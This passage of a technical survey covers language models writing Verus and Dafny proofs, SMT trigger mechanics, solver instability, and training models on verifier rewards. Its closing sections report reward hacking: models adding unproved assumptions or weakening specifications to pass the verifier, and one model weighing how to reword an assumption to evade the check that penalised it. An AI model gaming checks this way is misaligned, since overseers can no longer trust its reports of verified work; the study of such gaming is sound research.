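- **The full sequence s contains v.** Pick a position i where s has the value v. If i = 0, the first entry is v, which contradicts the condition. Otherwise v comes after the first entry, so the shortened sequence contains it too.

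For s = [4, 7, 9] and v = 7, the position is i = 1, and 7 is still in [7, 9]. The argument is correct, but the library lemma is enough for Verus, and the proof still passes after the 16 lines of case analysis are deleted.

Yang and colleagues explain that the model can't predict which steps the solver can take by itself. It writes down the facts that might be needed, and Verus checks whether they are enough. Verus accepts proofs with surplus facts, so its feedback doesn't push the model to remove them. The surplus lines use up tokens and make the proof harder to read and maintain. Removing lines and rerunning the verifier, as Mugnier and colleagues did with the assertions in Amazon's Dafny code, would find many of them.

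GPT-6 Sol's proofs show the same pattern. In those that Silva and colleagues examined, assertions made up 30% of the lines, compared with 24% in the original proofs, and the model repeated more code. In 200 solved tasks where lemmas had been removed, it restated only 11% of the removed lemmas on average, and in about a third of these tasks it wrote no new lemmas.

### Where the proofs fail

Inductive invariants are a major obstacle to verifying Anvil's controllers. A controller's specification describes a system that moves from state to state, and the proof has to show that a property holds in every reachable state. Often the property is true but not inductive, like s ≥ 0 in the summation loop, so the experts proved a stronger property that is inductive. To a model, this can look like making a difficult task harder. Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on 17% of normal controller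 tasks to this problem.

Newer models also have trouble with inductive proofs. One of Silva and colleagues' long targets concerns Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several machines consistent. More than a hundred of its levels require the same three inductive lemmas. Whenever GPT-6 Luna failed on one of these levels, it proved every required lemma except those three.

Sonnet 4.5 also had trouble with two ways that large projects organise their code. NRKernel hides the bodies of many definitions from other modules and provides lemmas about them instead. Sonnet tended to look for the hidden bodies when the lemmas would have been enough. In the storage system, a macro generates some functions at compile time. Sonnet could read the macro but didn't work out which functions it would produce.

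VeruSAGE-Bench leaves out some of Verus's features for concurrent code, where several threads use the same memory. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these features. Some tasks concern atomic operations, which other threads can't interrupt. The model has to add ghost code that records what each operation does to the shared state. Other tasks provide the invariant of an abstract protocol, and the model has to prove that one kind of step preserves it.

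Ribeiro and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna in four coding agents, which each repaired between 56 and 64 of 75 single gaps. When all the selected proofs in a module were missing, the agents repaired only 5 to 8 of 17 modules. The 20-minute limit on each task probably lowered the whole-module results more.

The seven single gaps that no agent filled all involved atomic operations, so at least one agent solved each of the 33 protocol tasks, where the invariant was already given. This suggests that proving a given invariant is often manageable and finding one is harder, although the Raft lemmas show that proving a given statement can also be hard.

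### Finishing the experts' proofs

Atmosphere's developers had not completed all their proofs, so Yang and colleagues gave some of the unfinished ones to Sonnet 4.5, which completed 33. Ten were lemmas in a single file, and proving them took 12 minutes and cost $11 in total. The other 23 came from a set of 25 functions with missing or incomplete proofs and cost $8.45 each on average.

For 17 of the 25 functions, the developers had written most of a proof but left one or two assumptions in it. Sonnet completed 16 of these proofs when given the partial version, but only 6 from scratch.

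Some of the lemmas in the single file could not be proved as written. One stated that removing the first entry of any non-empty sequence leaves no other entry with the same value. After several failed attempts, Sonnet found the counterexample [1, 1], where removing the first 1 leaves [1]. It proposed requiring that the sequence have no duplicates. Sonnet suggested changes to five lemmas in the file, and human experts confirmed all five.

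Changing the specification was right here, but it would count as cheating in the benchmark. A task-integrity check can detect that a statement has changed, but someone who knows the system has to decide whether the new statement still serves its purpose. Because of the added condition, every proof that uses the lemma must also now show that its sequence has no duplicates.

The benchmark tasks never require this judgment. They all come from finished proofs, so the code is known to meet its specification before the model starts. In ordinary development, a failed proof may mean that the code or the specification is wrong. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a system-wide goal into the right specifications for each function while also fixing bugs in the code. Opus 4.5's 94% measures how often it can supply a missing proof after people have written the specifications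 and fixed the code.

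## TLA-Verus: telling the solver which instances of a quantified fact to use

One of VeruSAGE's agents only adds instances of "for all" statements and witnesses for "there exists" statements. An SMT solver can find instances by itself, but its search is narrow, and a proof can fail because one obvious term is missing.

### How a trigger works

Suppose that a solver has this fact:

```
for all x:  f(x) > 0 and h(x) = 2        (trigger: f(x))
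```

The solver has to prove h(7) = 2, which follows from the fact by setting x to 7. It adds the negated goal, h(7) ≠ 2, and looks for a contradiction. The trigger allows it to apply the fact to a term t only if f(t) already appears in the problem. The problem contains h(7), 7 and 2, but no term of the form f(t), so the solver never uses the fact and stops without a proof.

One annotation before the goal repairs the proof:

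```
assert f(7) > 0;
```

The verifier has to prove this assertion first. Its negation contains f(7), which matches the trigger with x = 7, so the solver obtains f(7) > 0 and h(7) = 2. The first fact proves the assertion. f(7) is still in the problem when the solver tries to prove the goal, so it can use the same instance, and h(7) = 2 contradicts the negated goal, h(7) ≠ 2. The assertion doesn't mention h and helps only by adding the term f(7) to the problem, which lets the solver match the trigger.

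*Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada, 2025) gives a Verus proof that fails for the same reason. The proof assumes that every entry of a sequence s is even, with the trigger is_even(s[i]), and must show that dividing s[3] by 2 leaves no remainder. The goal contains s[3], but is_even(s[3]) appears nowhere, so Verus rejects the proof. Verus accepts it with the looser trigger s[i].

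The matching also uses known equalities, which is why it is called E-matching. Suppose the trigger is f(g(x)) and the problem contains f(b), which doesn't match the trigger as text. If the solver has already derived b = g(7), it treats f(b) as f(g(7)) and applies the fact with x = 7.

The goal often contains the term the solver needs to instantiate a quantified fact. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Verus loop that computes an upper bound ub for the entries of an array a. Its invariant is that a[j] ≤ ub for every j below the counter i. To check that a pass preserves the invariant, the solver assumes that it fails afterward, so some position k, at most i, has an entry a[k] above the new bound. The term a[k] matches the invariant's trigger, a[j]. If k < i, the resulting instance gives a[k] ≤ ub, and the new bound is never below ub. If k = i, the loop has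 just compared a[i] with the bound. Both cases lead to a contradiction without a hint from the programmer.

### A trigger that never stops firing

A loose trigger can fire too often. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, use this example:

```
for all x:  f(x+1) > f(x)        (trigger: f(x))
f(0) > 0
```

The term f(0) matches, and the instance for x = 0 introduces f(1), which also matches and introduces f(2), and so on without end. This is called a matching loop. Its first few steps can be useful. If the problem also states that f(3) < 0, three instances give f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which is a contradiction. Without that statement there is no contradiction to find, and the solver would keep creating instances forever.

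Solvers therefore limit the length of these chains. Terms in the original problem have depth 0, and a term that comes from an instance is one level deeper than the term that matched. Here f(1) has depth 1, f(2) has depth 2, and a limit of 3 is just enough to reach the contradiction.

A bad trigger can make the solver miss a proof, but it can't make a false statement provable. The statement "for all x, P(x)" implies P(t) for every term t, and the trigger only determines which of these instances the solver uses. If a few of them contradict the negated goal, the full statement does too. The solver runs out of things to try and answers "unknown" when it has too few instances, and it runs out of time when it has too many.

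Dafny and Verus balance these risks differently. Dafny makes more facts available and picks triggers more liberally, while Verus keeps both to a minimum so that it responds quickly. Bai and colleagues first deleted every assertion that the proofs in four Verus projects didn't need, which was more than half of the assertions. They then added 49 facts about sequences, sets and maps that Dafny provides by default. These facts made another 2% to 9% of the remaining assertions unnecessary, but about 2% of functions took twice as long to verify, and one function in Anvil went from 3.5 seconds to 43.6.

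Looser triggers had a similar effect. In IronKV, a key-value store, letting Verus use every valid trigger made 12% of the previously necessary assertions unnecessary and broke one proof. The same setting broke many proofs in the larger projects.

### Temporal proofs, translated in two ways

Proofs about how a system behaves over time use many quantifiers. Engineers at Amazon, MongoDB and elsewhere use the TLA+ language to describe distributed systems. A TLA+ specification defines which infinite sequences of states a system can go through. The properties to prove are either safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) or liveness properties (something good eventually happens).

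Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, translate such specifications into Verus with the temporal logic library from Anvil. The library represents an execution as a function from the natural numbers to states. "Always P" becomes "for all i, P holds in state i", and "eventually P" becomes "there is an i such that P holds in state i". The property that every request eventually gets an answer turns into this:

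for all i, if a request is waiting in state i, there is a j ≥ i such that state j contains the answer

A proof of it has to pick the right instances of the system's assumptions and construct a suitable j.

The researchers compared TranSpec, a program that translates by fixed rules, with a language model translator whose output a second model session reviews. They ran both on 16,459 pairs of a specification and a property from 838 public repositories. TranSpec produced 5,160 usable tasks, and the language model produced 12,352. One of Anthropic's Opus models then wrote the proofs, with a reviewing session and mechanical checks against unproved assumptions. It proved 3,094 of TranSpec's tasks.

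For a direct comparison, they drew 500 of the pairs that Opus had already proved in TranSpec's version and had it prove the language model's version too. It succeeded on 492. Four of the remaining eight ran out of budget and four failed because of an error at the provider. A later rerun proved those four. The figures for the 492 pairs are:

| Average per proof | Fixed rules | Language model's translation |
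|---|---|---|
| Verus runs that ended in a trigger error | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Verus runs that ended in an unknown name | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Verus runs in which the proof itself failed | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Cost | $1.67 | $2.07 |

Verus reports a trigger error when it finds no valid trigger for a quantifier or rejects the one in the file, and it stops before running the solver. Each translation had passed this stage before Opus saw it, so the errors must come from quantifiers that Opus wrote in its proofs. Opus ran into at least one such error in two thirds of its proofs for the language model's translations, compared with 8% for TranSpec's. It isn't clear why, and one might have expected the opposite, because TranSpec's output contains three times as many "for all" statements and specifies triggers for fewer of them.

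The language model's translations were easier for the solver. In the median pair, Z3 created 27% fewer instances and used 14% less of its resource budget, probably because there were fewer quantifiers to match. But Opus needs another turn after each trigger error to read the file and the error message again. The language model's version was more expensive in 71% of pairs, by a median of 19%, although the finished proofs were about equally long.

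The comparison favours TranSpec in one respect, because Opus had already proved all 500 pairs in TranSpec's version, so the expensive failures on that side were excluded. TranSpec also couldn't translate 63% of the original pairs. It is cheaper where it works, but the language model covers more than twice as many properties.

Neither translation comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the TLA+ original. While selecting test tasks, the researchers found a pair of translations that contained opposite claims about the same specification. A faithful translation can also carry over a fault in the original. One specification describes a leader-election protocol, and the property is that no two machines lead in the same term. Opus first claimed it was false and gave a ten-step counterexample. The reviewing session found that the first step was impossible, because the specification required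 the set of messages to equal two different sets at once. Opus then proved the property, which holds because no machine in a cluster of two or more can ever become a candidate.

### Eleven models on forty tasks

Strelbytska and colleagues also selected 40 pairs, ten for each of four types of property, and gave them to eleven models. Each model had three attempts per task, and in each attempt it could correct its proof until Verus had checked it ten times. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of the three attempts, with the success rate of single attempts in brackets:

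| Model | Fixed rules | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 100 (92.5) | 100 (83.3) |
| Grok 4.5 | 95 (90.8) | 97.5 (90) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.5 (82.5) | 97.5 (87.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 (70.8) | 90 (78.3) |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 80 (68.3) | 82.5 (60) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75 (60.8) | 75 (52.5) |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 (40.8) | 67.5 (52.5) |
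| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.5 (10.8) | 12.5 (7.5) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15 (5) | 2.5 (0.8) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The researchers suggest that the language model's translations are easier to prove, since nine of the eleven models did at least as well on them as on the fixed-rule translations. The success rates for single attempts don't support this, because three models did better on the language model's translations and six did worse. The average rates are almost equal, at 57% for the fixed rules and 56% for the language model.

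Liveness was the hardest type of property. The eleven models together solved 58 of 110 liveness tasks on TranSpec's translations, compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other types. Triggers are part of the reason. On tasks a model never solved, 24% of attempts at liveness properties ended in a trigger error, compared with 6% to 11% for the other types. On VerusBench, the collection of small programs, the figure was 2%.

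Forty tasks are too few to separate models with similar scores, because each task is worth 2.5 points and the researchers ran the test only once. The tasks' variety is also limited, because they come from 32 specifications, and two repositories supply eleven of them. To find ten safety tasks, the researchers had to include material that models may have seen in training. Opus had already proved every task while building the set, which may favour Claude Opus 5. Two models have reached the maximum score. The researchers didn't publish the translated tasks with the paper, so others can't easily repeat the test.

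### Letting a model propose the terms

In Verus, a model supplies a missing term by writing an assertion. A model can also give the term directly to the solver, as in LinguaArray, a system for formulas about arrays that Lv, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays*. In their simplest example, a program stores a negative number x at position t of an array, and a "for all" statement requires every entry to be at least 0. The solver finds the contradiction as soon as it applies the statement to t. In larger formulas, auxiliary definitions hide such terms, and the usual triggers miss them.

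The language model reads the formula and proposes a few terms. LinguaArray replaces each "for all" statement with its instances for these terms and passes the result to Z3 or cvc5. This is sound for the same reason triggers are. The original formula implies the instances, so if the instances are contradictory, the original is too. If the instances aren't contradictory, the result is inconclusive, and LinguaArray prompts the model for other terms.

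LinguaArray also searches for solutions, meaning values that make the formula true. Here the language model proposes extra constraints, such as requiring two positions to differ. Any solution of the stricter formula also solves the original, but a contradiction in the stricter formula might come from the added constraints. LinguaArray accepts a contradiction only if the solver also proves that the original formula implies every added constraint. Without this check, the constraints would act like unproved "assume" statements.

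The difference between the two answers matters for verification, because a verifier sends the solver a negated condition. A contradiction proves the condition, whereas a solution is a counterexample. Lv and colleagues tested 1,015 formulas with a limit of 20 minutes each, including the language model's response time. Adding up their results by type of answer gives:

| Method | Contradictions | Solutions | Total |
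|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 alone | 28 | 113 | 141 |
| Z3 with random proposals | 50 | 386 | 436 |
| Z3 with LinguaArray | 164 | 537 | 701 |
| cvc5 alone, competition settings | 155 | 233 | 388 |

Random proposals account for about half of LinguaArray's total gain over Z3 but only 22 of the 136 additional contradictions, so the language model's choice of terms clearly mattered for proving conditions. Yet cvc5 with its competition settings found nearly as many contradictions without a language model. Z3 ran with its default settings, and internal errors kept it from solving any of the 137 formulas that involved floating-point numbers. The fivefold increase in Lv and colleagues' headline result is therefore weak evidence of how much a verifier would gain.

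AquaForte, an earlier system from the same group, works on formulas with unknown functions. It has a language model propose triggers and complete definitions for these functions (Lv, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions*). One example formula requires that f(2x) = 2x and g(2x) = 2x for every real number x, and the language model suggests f(x) = x and g(x) = x. If the solver confirms that the definitions satisfy the formula, the formula has a solution. If it refutes them, AquaForte excludes only this combination and continues. Both steps are sound, and the proposed triggers are harmless for the reason given above.

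The suggested definitions show that f and g can be equal, but not that they must be. To prove that they must be, the solver needs an instance of the quantified fact. Any real number y equals 2·(y/2), so setting x to y/2 gives f(y) = y = g(y). On a set of 1,481 formulas, AquaForte solved 80% more than Z3 alone and 184% more than cvc5 alone, with the largest gains on formulas that have solutions. Lv, Han and colleagues describe its improvement on contradictory formulas as limited.

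### Why a proof that passed can fail tomorrow

Since the solver's search depends on which terms appear and when, a change unrelated to the proof can make it fail, a problem known as proof instability. Renaming a variable, moving a function, changing the solver's random seed or installing a new version may be enough. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, explain that solvers often break ties by the order of statements in the input, so a different order can lead to a different search, which may take exponentially longer. In interviews with solver users, instability ranked second among more than 100 concerns.

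Mariposa, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the standard tool for measuring solver instability. It takes a formula from a verifier such as Dafny or F* and generates variants with the same meaning by shuffling the statements, renaming symbols and changing the random seed. It then runs the solver on each variant. A formula is stable if the solver succeeds on nearly all the variants, unsolvable if it fails on nearly all of them, and unstable otherwise. Zhou and colleagues found instability in both Z3 and cvc5.

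In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) applied a similar test to 60,000 variants, changing only the order of statements. They also counted a formula as unstable if its solving times varied by at least as much as their average. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen formulas were unstable, depending on the solver and the source, which they say is in line with earlier results. Among formulas chosen for their difficulty, the share was 1% to 29%. The formulas came from model checking, symbolic execution and a solver competition, so the rates for Dafny or Verus may differ.

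One cause turned out to be a flaw in how solvers count depth. Cebeci and colleagues add a second fact to their example, f(f(x)) > f(x+2) > f(x) for all x. Each instance of it creates two new terms, so they let it add 3 to the depth instead of 1. The limit is still 3, and the problem again states that f(3) < 0. The solver can now reach f(2) in two ways:

- **Using the first fact twice:** f(2) gets depth 2. One more step is allowed, which gives f(3) > f(2) and the contradiction.
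- **Using the second fact once:** f(2) gets depth 3. Another step would exceed the limit, so the solver answers "unknown".

The outcome depends on which fact the solver happens to use first. Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 so that it keeps the smallest depth it has found for a term, and Z3 has included the change since version 5.0. They tested it on 55 formulas from a part of Mariposa's collection known for instability, with 100 variants of each. Before the change, 27 formulas had some variants that Z3 proved and others on which it answered "unknown", compared with only 4 afterwards. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts fell only slightly, from 1,813 to 1,779, or about a third of all runs.

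Amrollahi and colleagues try to make the variants identical before they reach the solver. Their program replaces the user's names with numbered placeholders, so that f(x) + y ≥ v - 12 becomes @1(@2) + @3 ≥ @4 - 12. It sorts the statements by these patterns, renames all symbols in order of appearance, and sorts again. A perfect version would map all variants to the same text, but that is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing so. The approximate version makes running times more consistent with little extra computation. It can't help when the solver itself changes or when an edit to the program alters the formula.

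### Reproducing the verdict

Instability doesn't make an accepted proof wrong, but anyone who reruns the verifier and sees the proof fail can't tell whether the proof is flawed or the solver's search just happened to fail that time.

Model-written proofs may be especially prone to this. If a proof passes with 30% of random seeds, a tool that tries ten seeds and stops at the first success will report it as verified with probability 1 - 0.7^10, or about 97%. A reader who runs it once with another seed has a 70% chance of seeing it fail. Requiring the proof to pass under several seeds would filter out most such cases.

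The usual precaution is to pin the versions of all tools. Strelbytska and colleagues use an April 2026 release of Verus, because its syntax changes between releases and a later one rejects every task in their collection before checking the proof. However, a pinned version doesn't receive later corrections, including those for soundness bugs.

Confirming a result with a different solver is harder still. Shah and colleagues ran several solvers on formulas from projects that developers had already verified with Z3. Within 60 seconds, cvc5 proved 95.3% of a held-out set of Verus formulas, and Alt-Ergo proved 82.8%. On formulas from F*, they proved only 54.9% and 59.3%, respectively. Shah and colleagues' own solver, Sundance, records a proof whenever it finds a contradiction, so others can check the result without repeating the search.

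## Training models on the verifier's verdict

Most of the systems described so far leave the language model unchanged and use the verifier only to check its output. The verifier's verdict can also help train the model. Training usually needs examples that somebody has judged, but a verifier judges proof annotations automatically, often within seconds. Mistakes in training are fairly harmless, because the verifier still checks every proof the trained model writes.

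Developers use the verdict in two ways. In supervised training, they collect attempts that the verifier accepted and train a model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, each of which receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

### Growing a collection from almost nothing

Supervised training needs many examples, but people have written few proofs for Verus. GitHub had fewer than 500 Rust files verified with it in 2024, according to *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu et al., 2024). The paper's system, SAFE, started from 45,395 small Rust functions without specifications or proofs. GPT-4o wrote the first specifications and proofs. After a month of continuous use, it had proved fewer than 20% of the programs, but these proofs were enough to start training DeepSeekCoder, an open model.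 The trained model tried the programs again, and the researchers trained the next version on the larger set of proofs that Verus accepted. In the end, they had 9,706 verified functions.

SAFE also trained on failed proofs. When the model proved a program after several attempts, SAFE stored an earlier failed proof, Verus's error message and the successful proof as one example of a repair.

The specifications had to be neither too easy nor too hard to prove. For a binary search, Verus can prove without any annotations that the returned position is at least 0, so the model would learn nothing from this postcondition. A complete specification might be too hard to prove in the early rounds. SAFE kept specifications that accepted at least 80% of known input-output pairs and rejected at least 60% of the pairs whose output SAFE had changed at random.

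The introduction to Chen and colleagues' paper reports that the trained model proved 43% of VerusBench directly and 79% when it could repair its proofs, while GPT-4o proved 12% directly. The abstract gives different overall figures, 53% for the trained model and 14% for GPT-4o.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used a model to translate Dafny programs into Verus. It added accepted translations to the model's prompt as examples for later ones, rather than training the model on them. A translation with a weak specification would make a bad example, so AlphaVerus also asks a model to try to meet each new specification with trivial code, such as code that always returns an empty array, and discards the translation if Verus accepts that code. With the collected examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 70B wrote verified code for 33% of a Verus version of HumanEval, a set of small programming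 tasks.

### VeruSyn: from 10,000 verified programs to 6.9 million

Neither method can produce more verified programs than its source collection contains. The programs also consist mostly of loops. Loop invariants appear in 46% of SAFE's programs and 79% of AlphaVerus's, but in fewer than 10% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called VeruSyn.

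They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on SAFE's data, using prompts that ask for a proof and end with a Rust program. Then they gave the trained model only the opening of the prompt, and the model continued it by making up a program with a specification and then writing an annotated version. They stopped when 95% of the latest 500 programs duplicated earlier ones.

To cover more of Verus's features, experts wrote almost 1,000 seed programs, each illustrating one point from the Verus tutorial. The model wrote 2,000 new programs for each seed, with the relevant part of the tutorial in its prompt. The experts then added seeds for features that were still rare.

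Di and colleagues went through the whole process twice, using a model trained on the first round's programs for the second. The two rounds together gave these totals:

| Stage | Programs |
|---|---|
| Written by the model | 43.2 million |
| Left after removing duplicates | 14.7 million |
| Accepted by Verus, some after one repair | 7.7 million |
| Accepted by a newer version of Verus | 6.9 million |

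They also rejected proofs that changed the specification or added unproved assumptions.

Verus accepted about 24% of the distinct programs that the model generated without a seed in the first round, and 84% in the second. Di and colleagues take this as a sign that the model improved, but the model writes the problems as well as the proofs, so the rate could also have risen because the problems got easier.

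Most of these programs are too short to teach a model how to build a long systems proof, so the researchers recorded a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it worked on 2,000 of the synthetic programs and on 289 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks from three systems. They took 4,557 examples from the successful runs, which include Sonnet's reasoning, its failed attempts and Verus's error messages.

They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, first on the 6.9 million programs and then on the 4,557 examples. For testing, they used the other 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, which come from systems that were not in the training data. Each model had 100 attempts per task and, if all of them failed, up to 500 attempts at repair:

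| Model | Systems tasks proved | VerusBench tasks proved | Cost per systems task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 76% | $39.24 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 17% | $16.93 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 19% | 14% | |
| Qwen, SAFE's data | 11% | 70% | |
| Qwen, AlphaVerus's data | 15% | 27% | |
| Qwen, only the 6.9 million programs | 20% | 84% | |
| Qwen, only the 4,557 examples | 41% | 58% | |
| Qwen, all VeruSyn data | 49% | 83% | $0.61 |

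SAFE's data made Qwen much better at small programs but worse at systems code. VeruSyn's synthetic programs also helped mainly with small programs, and most of the gain on systems code came from the 4,557 recorded examples. Qwen still proved at least 35% of the systems tasks within 100 attempts when trained on all the recorded examples and only 0.5% of the synthetic programs, compared with 39% when trained on the full data.

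The quality of the recorded model also mattered. Qwen proved only 22% of the systems tasks when trained on recordings of o4-mini, compared with 49% when trained on Sonnet's. VeruSyn therefore works largely by training a cheaper model to imitate Sonnet, using Verus to select the runs it learns from.

The gains carried over to unseen systems. Qwen's success rate rose from 16% to 64% on the memory allocator and from 6% to 32% on Atmosphere. On Anvil's controllers it rose only from 2% to 10%, but 44 of the 63 Anvil tasks were too long for Qwen and counted as failures.

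The cost comparison is less favourable to VeruSyn than it looks. The $39.24 for Sonnet covers up to 600 separate attempts, which is an expensive way to use a strong model. Sonnet 4.5 proved 81% of all 849 tasks at $5.60 each in the general coding agent that Yang and colleagues tested. That is about nine times VeruSyn's cost, with a much higher success rate, although the two sets of tasks differ. VeruSyn's $0.61 also excludes roughly 50 hours of training on 32 graphics processors and the computing time to run Verus.

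In a single attempt, the trained Qwen proves 7% of the systems tasks, while Sonnet proves 26%. Giving Qwen many attempts, each of which takes little compute, makes up for much of this difference.

### When every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning has trouble with tasks on which a model almost never succeeds. A common method, GRPO, has the model make several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. If r is the reward for one attempt, the attempt's advantage is:

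A = (r - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt at a task gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If an attempt earns 1 when it verifies and 0 otherwise, and succeeds with probability p, a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 - p^K - (1-p)^K. For p = 1% and K = 8, this is about 8%, so the model learns nothing from the other 92% of groups.

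Partial credit can help, but the model may learn to earn only partial credit. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT thesis, Max Tan gave models 1 point for a Dafny program that verified and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The models had to write the code as well as the annotations. In one run, a 30-billion-parameter model had four attempts per task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of attempts that compiled rose from about 5% to 67%, but the share that verified rose only from 1–2% to about 10%.

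The share of held-out tasks (tasks kept out of training) that the model solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%, counting a task as solved if any of the four attempts verified. The right starting point is 5.4%, not the 9.7% given in the thesis's abstract, which is the average reward of a smaller model in a different run and includes partial credit.

The model in this run learned little about repairing proofs. In the logged held-out runs, 87 of its 90 successes came on the first attempt. After a failure in training, it often submitted an empty or nearly empty program.

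### Credit for part of a proof

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ties partial credit to the proof itself. In its annotation-repair task, the model receives correct code with its specification and has to restore the missing annotations. One example is a method that searches an array for x and returns a position i, which equals the array's length if x isn't there. The missing annotations are two loop invariants: i stays between 0 and the array's length, and no entry before i equals x.

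The model has up to 20 turns. In each turn it can run the verifier, run the code on an input, check whether it has broken the rules, or submit a proof. It can submit more than once, and its best submission counts.

A separate program runs the verifier and computes the reward. It keeps its own copies of the specification and the verifier's results, which the model cannot edit, so the model gains nothing by falsely claiming that its proof passed.

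Before the model starts, the program counts the unproved obligations in five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as array bounds), loop invariants and termination. If a category c starts with N obligations and the verifier reports e failures for the submission, then:

- score for category c = max(0, N - e) / N
- partial credit = the weighted average of these scores

For annotation repair, loop invariants have weight 1, postconditions 0.5 and the other categories 0.25. Suppose a task has three open postconditions and two open invariant obligations, and a submission leaves one of each unproved. The category scores are 2/3 and 1/2, so the partial credit is (0.5\*2/3 + 1\*1/2) / 1.5, or about 0.56. Because the counts of open obligations are fixed in advance, a model can't earn credit by adding the invariant "true" and proving it.

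Some of these obligations come from annotations in the original proof that are hidden from the model. The program inserts each hidden annotation into the submission as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are enough to prove it. It doesn't insert them as loop invariants because the verifier assumes all invariants at the start of each pass through the loop, so a hidden invariant could help prove itself. Houdini has to repeat its checks for a similar reason.

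About two thirds of the original DafnyBench annotations didn't qualify, because the verifier could already prove them from the bare program. Most DafnyBench repair tasks have no hidden assertions left, so their partial credit depends only on the obligations from the specification.

The program then adds 2 points for a complete proof and subtracts points for breaking the rules:

| Result | Reward |
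|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | -1 to 0 |
| No submission | -1.5 |
| Added an unproved assumption | -2 or less |

A correct proof that differs from the original may fail some hidden assertions, but it still earns at least 2 points.

### How much partial credit helped

Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters on DafnyBench and compared several kinds of training. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks the model solved:

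| Training | Annotations only | Code and annotations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Supervised, on the original proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reward for complete proofs only | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7 | 93.5 |

When the model had to write only the annotations, partial credit raised the success rate by 1.5 points, or two of the 129 held-out tasks. The untrained model already solved two thirds of these tasks, so it probably had enough successes to learn from with the simpler reward. Partial credit made a much larger difference when the model also had to write the code. Even after training, the model repaired fewer proofs than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (90.7%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (95.4%).

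Ma and colleagues trained the supervised model only on finished proofs but tested it over many turns, where it had to respond to errors, so its result doesn't show that supervised training is worse in general. VeruSyn's most useful examples included the errors and repairs that led to a proof. A fairer supervised baseline would be trained on successful multi-turn runs.

The largest gain came on SWE-Proof, whose tasks model changes to real Python projects in Nagini, a verifier for Python. The 35-billion-parameter model went from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair. When its first submission failed, it went on to succeed in 9% of cases early in training and 49% late in training, so it learned to repair its proofs. Even with partial credit, the smaller models never got above 3.4% on these tasks.

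Ma and colleagues tested the model on the held-out tasks every five training steps and reported the best result, which favours the trained models over the untrained one. They say every result covers the full held-out set, which has 58 repair tasks for SWE-Proof, but no whole number of tasks out of 58 gives 3.1%. Both SWE-Proof scores fit a test on 32 tasks, with 1 solved before training and 22 after, so they may come from a smaller sample.

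The annotation-repair model also helped train another model to write code and annotations together. It rewrote the annotations of each submission, and the better of the two versions counted. With this help, the second model solved 93.5% of the DafnyBench tasks, compared with 88.7% in a run without it.

### Transfer to other verifiers

Ma and colleagues then tested the trained models on versions of HumanEval in three languages. They used the model trained on DafnyBench for Dafny and Verus, and the one trained on SWE-Proof for Nagini:

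| Test | Annotations only, before and after | Code and annotations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 54.5% → 70.0% | 67.9% → 92.4% |
| Nagini | 23.1% → 36.4% | 40.7% → 54.4% |
| Verus | 9.5% → 13.1% | 17.2% → 36.6% |

Only the Verus test used a verifier that was new to the trained model. For annotations alone, the gain on that test was three tasks out of 84, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). The gain for code and annotations together was statistically significant, so some skill carries over. But there is little evidence so far that training on one verifier's annotations teaches a model to write another's. VeruSyn's results on unseen systems are stronger, but its training and test tasks all used Verus.

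### Rewarding the verdict alone

Rewarding a model only for the verifier's verdict also rewards cheating, because a model that adds "assume false" or weakens a postcondition gets the same verdict as one that finds a proof. At the start of Ma and colleagues' DafnyBench runs, 10% to 45% of submissions broke the rules, depending on the model. With penalties in place, this share fell to almost zero for the largest model.

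In one run, the specification was impossible to meet. The model identified this and added an unproved assumption. The verifier then reported that every obligation was proved. The separate check detected the assumption and applied the penalty. In the next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

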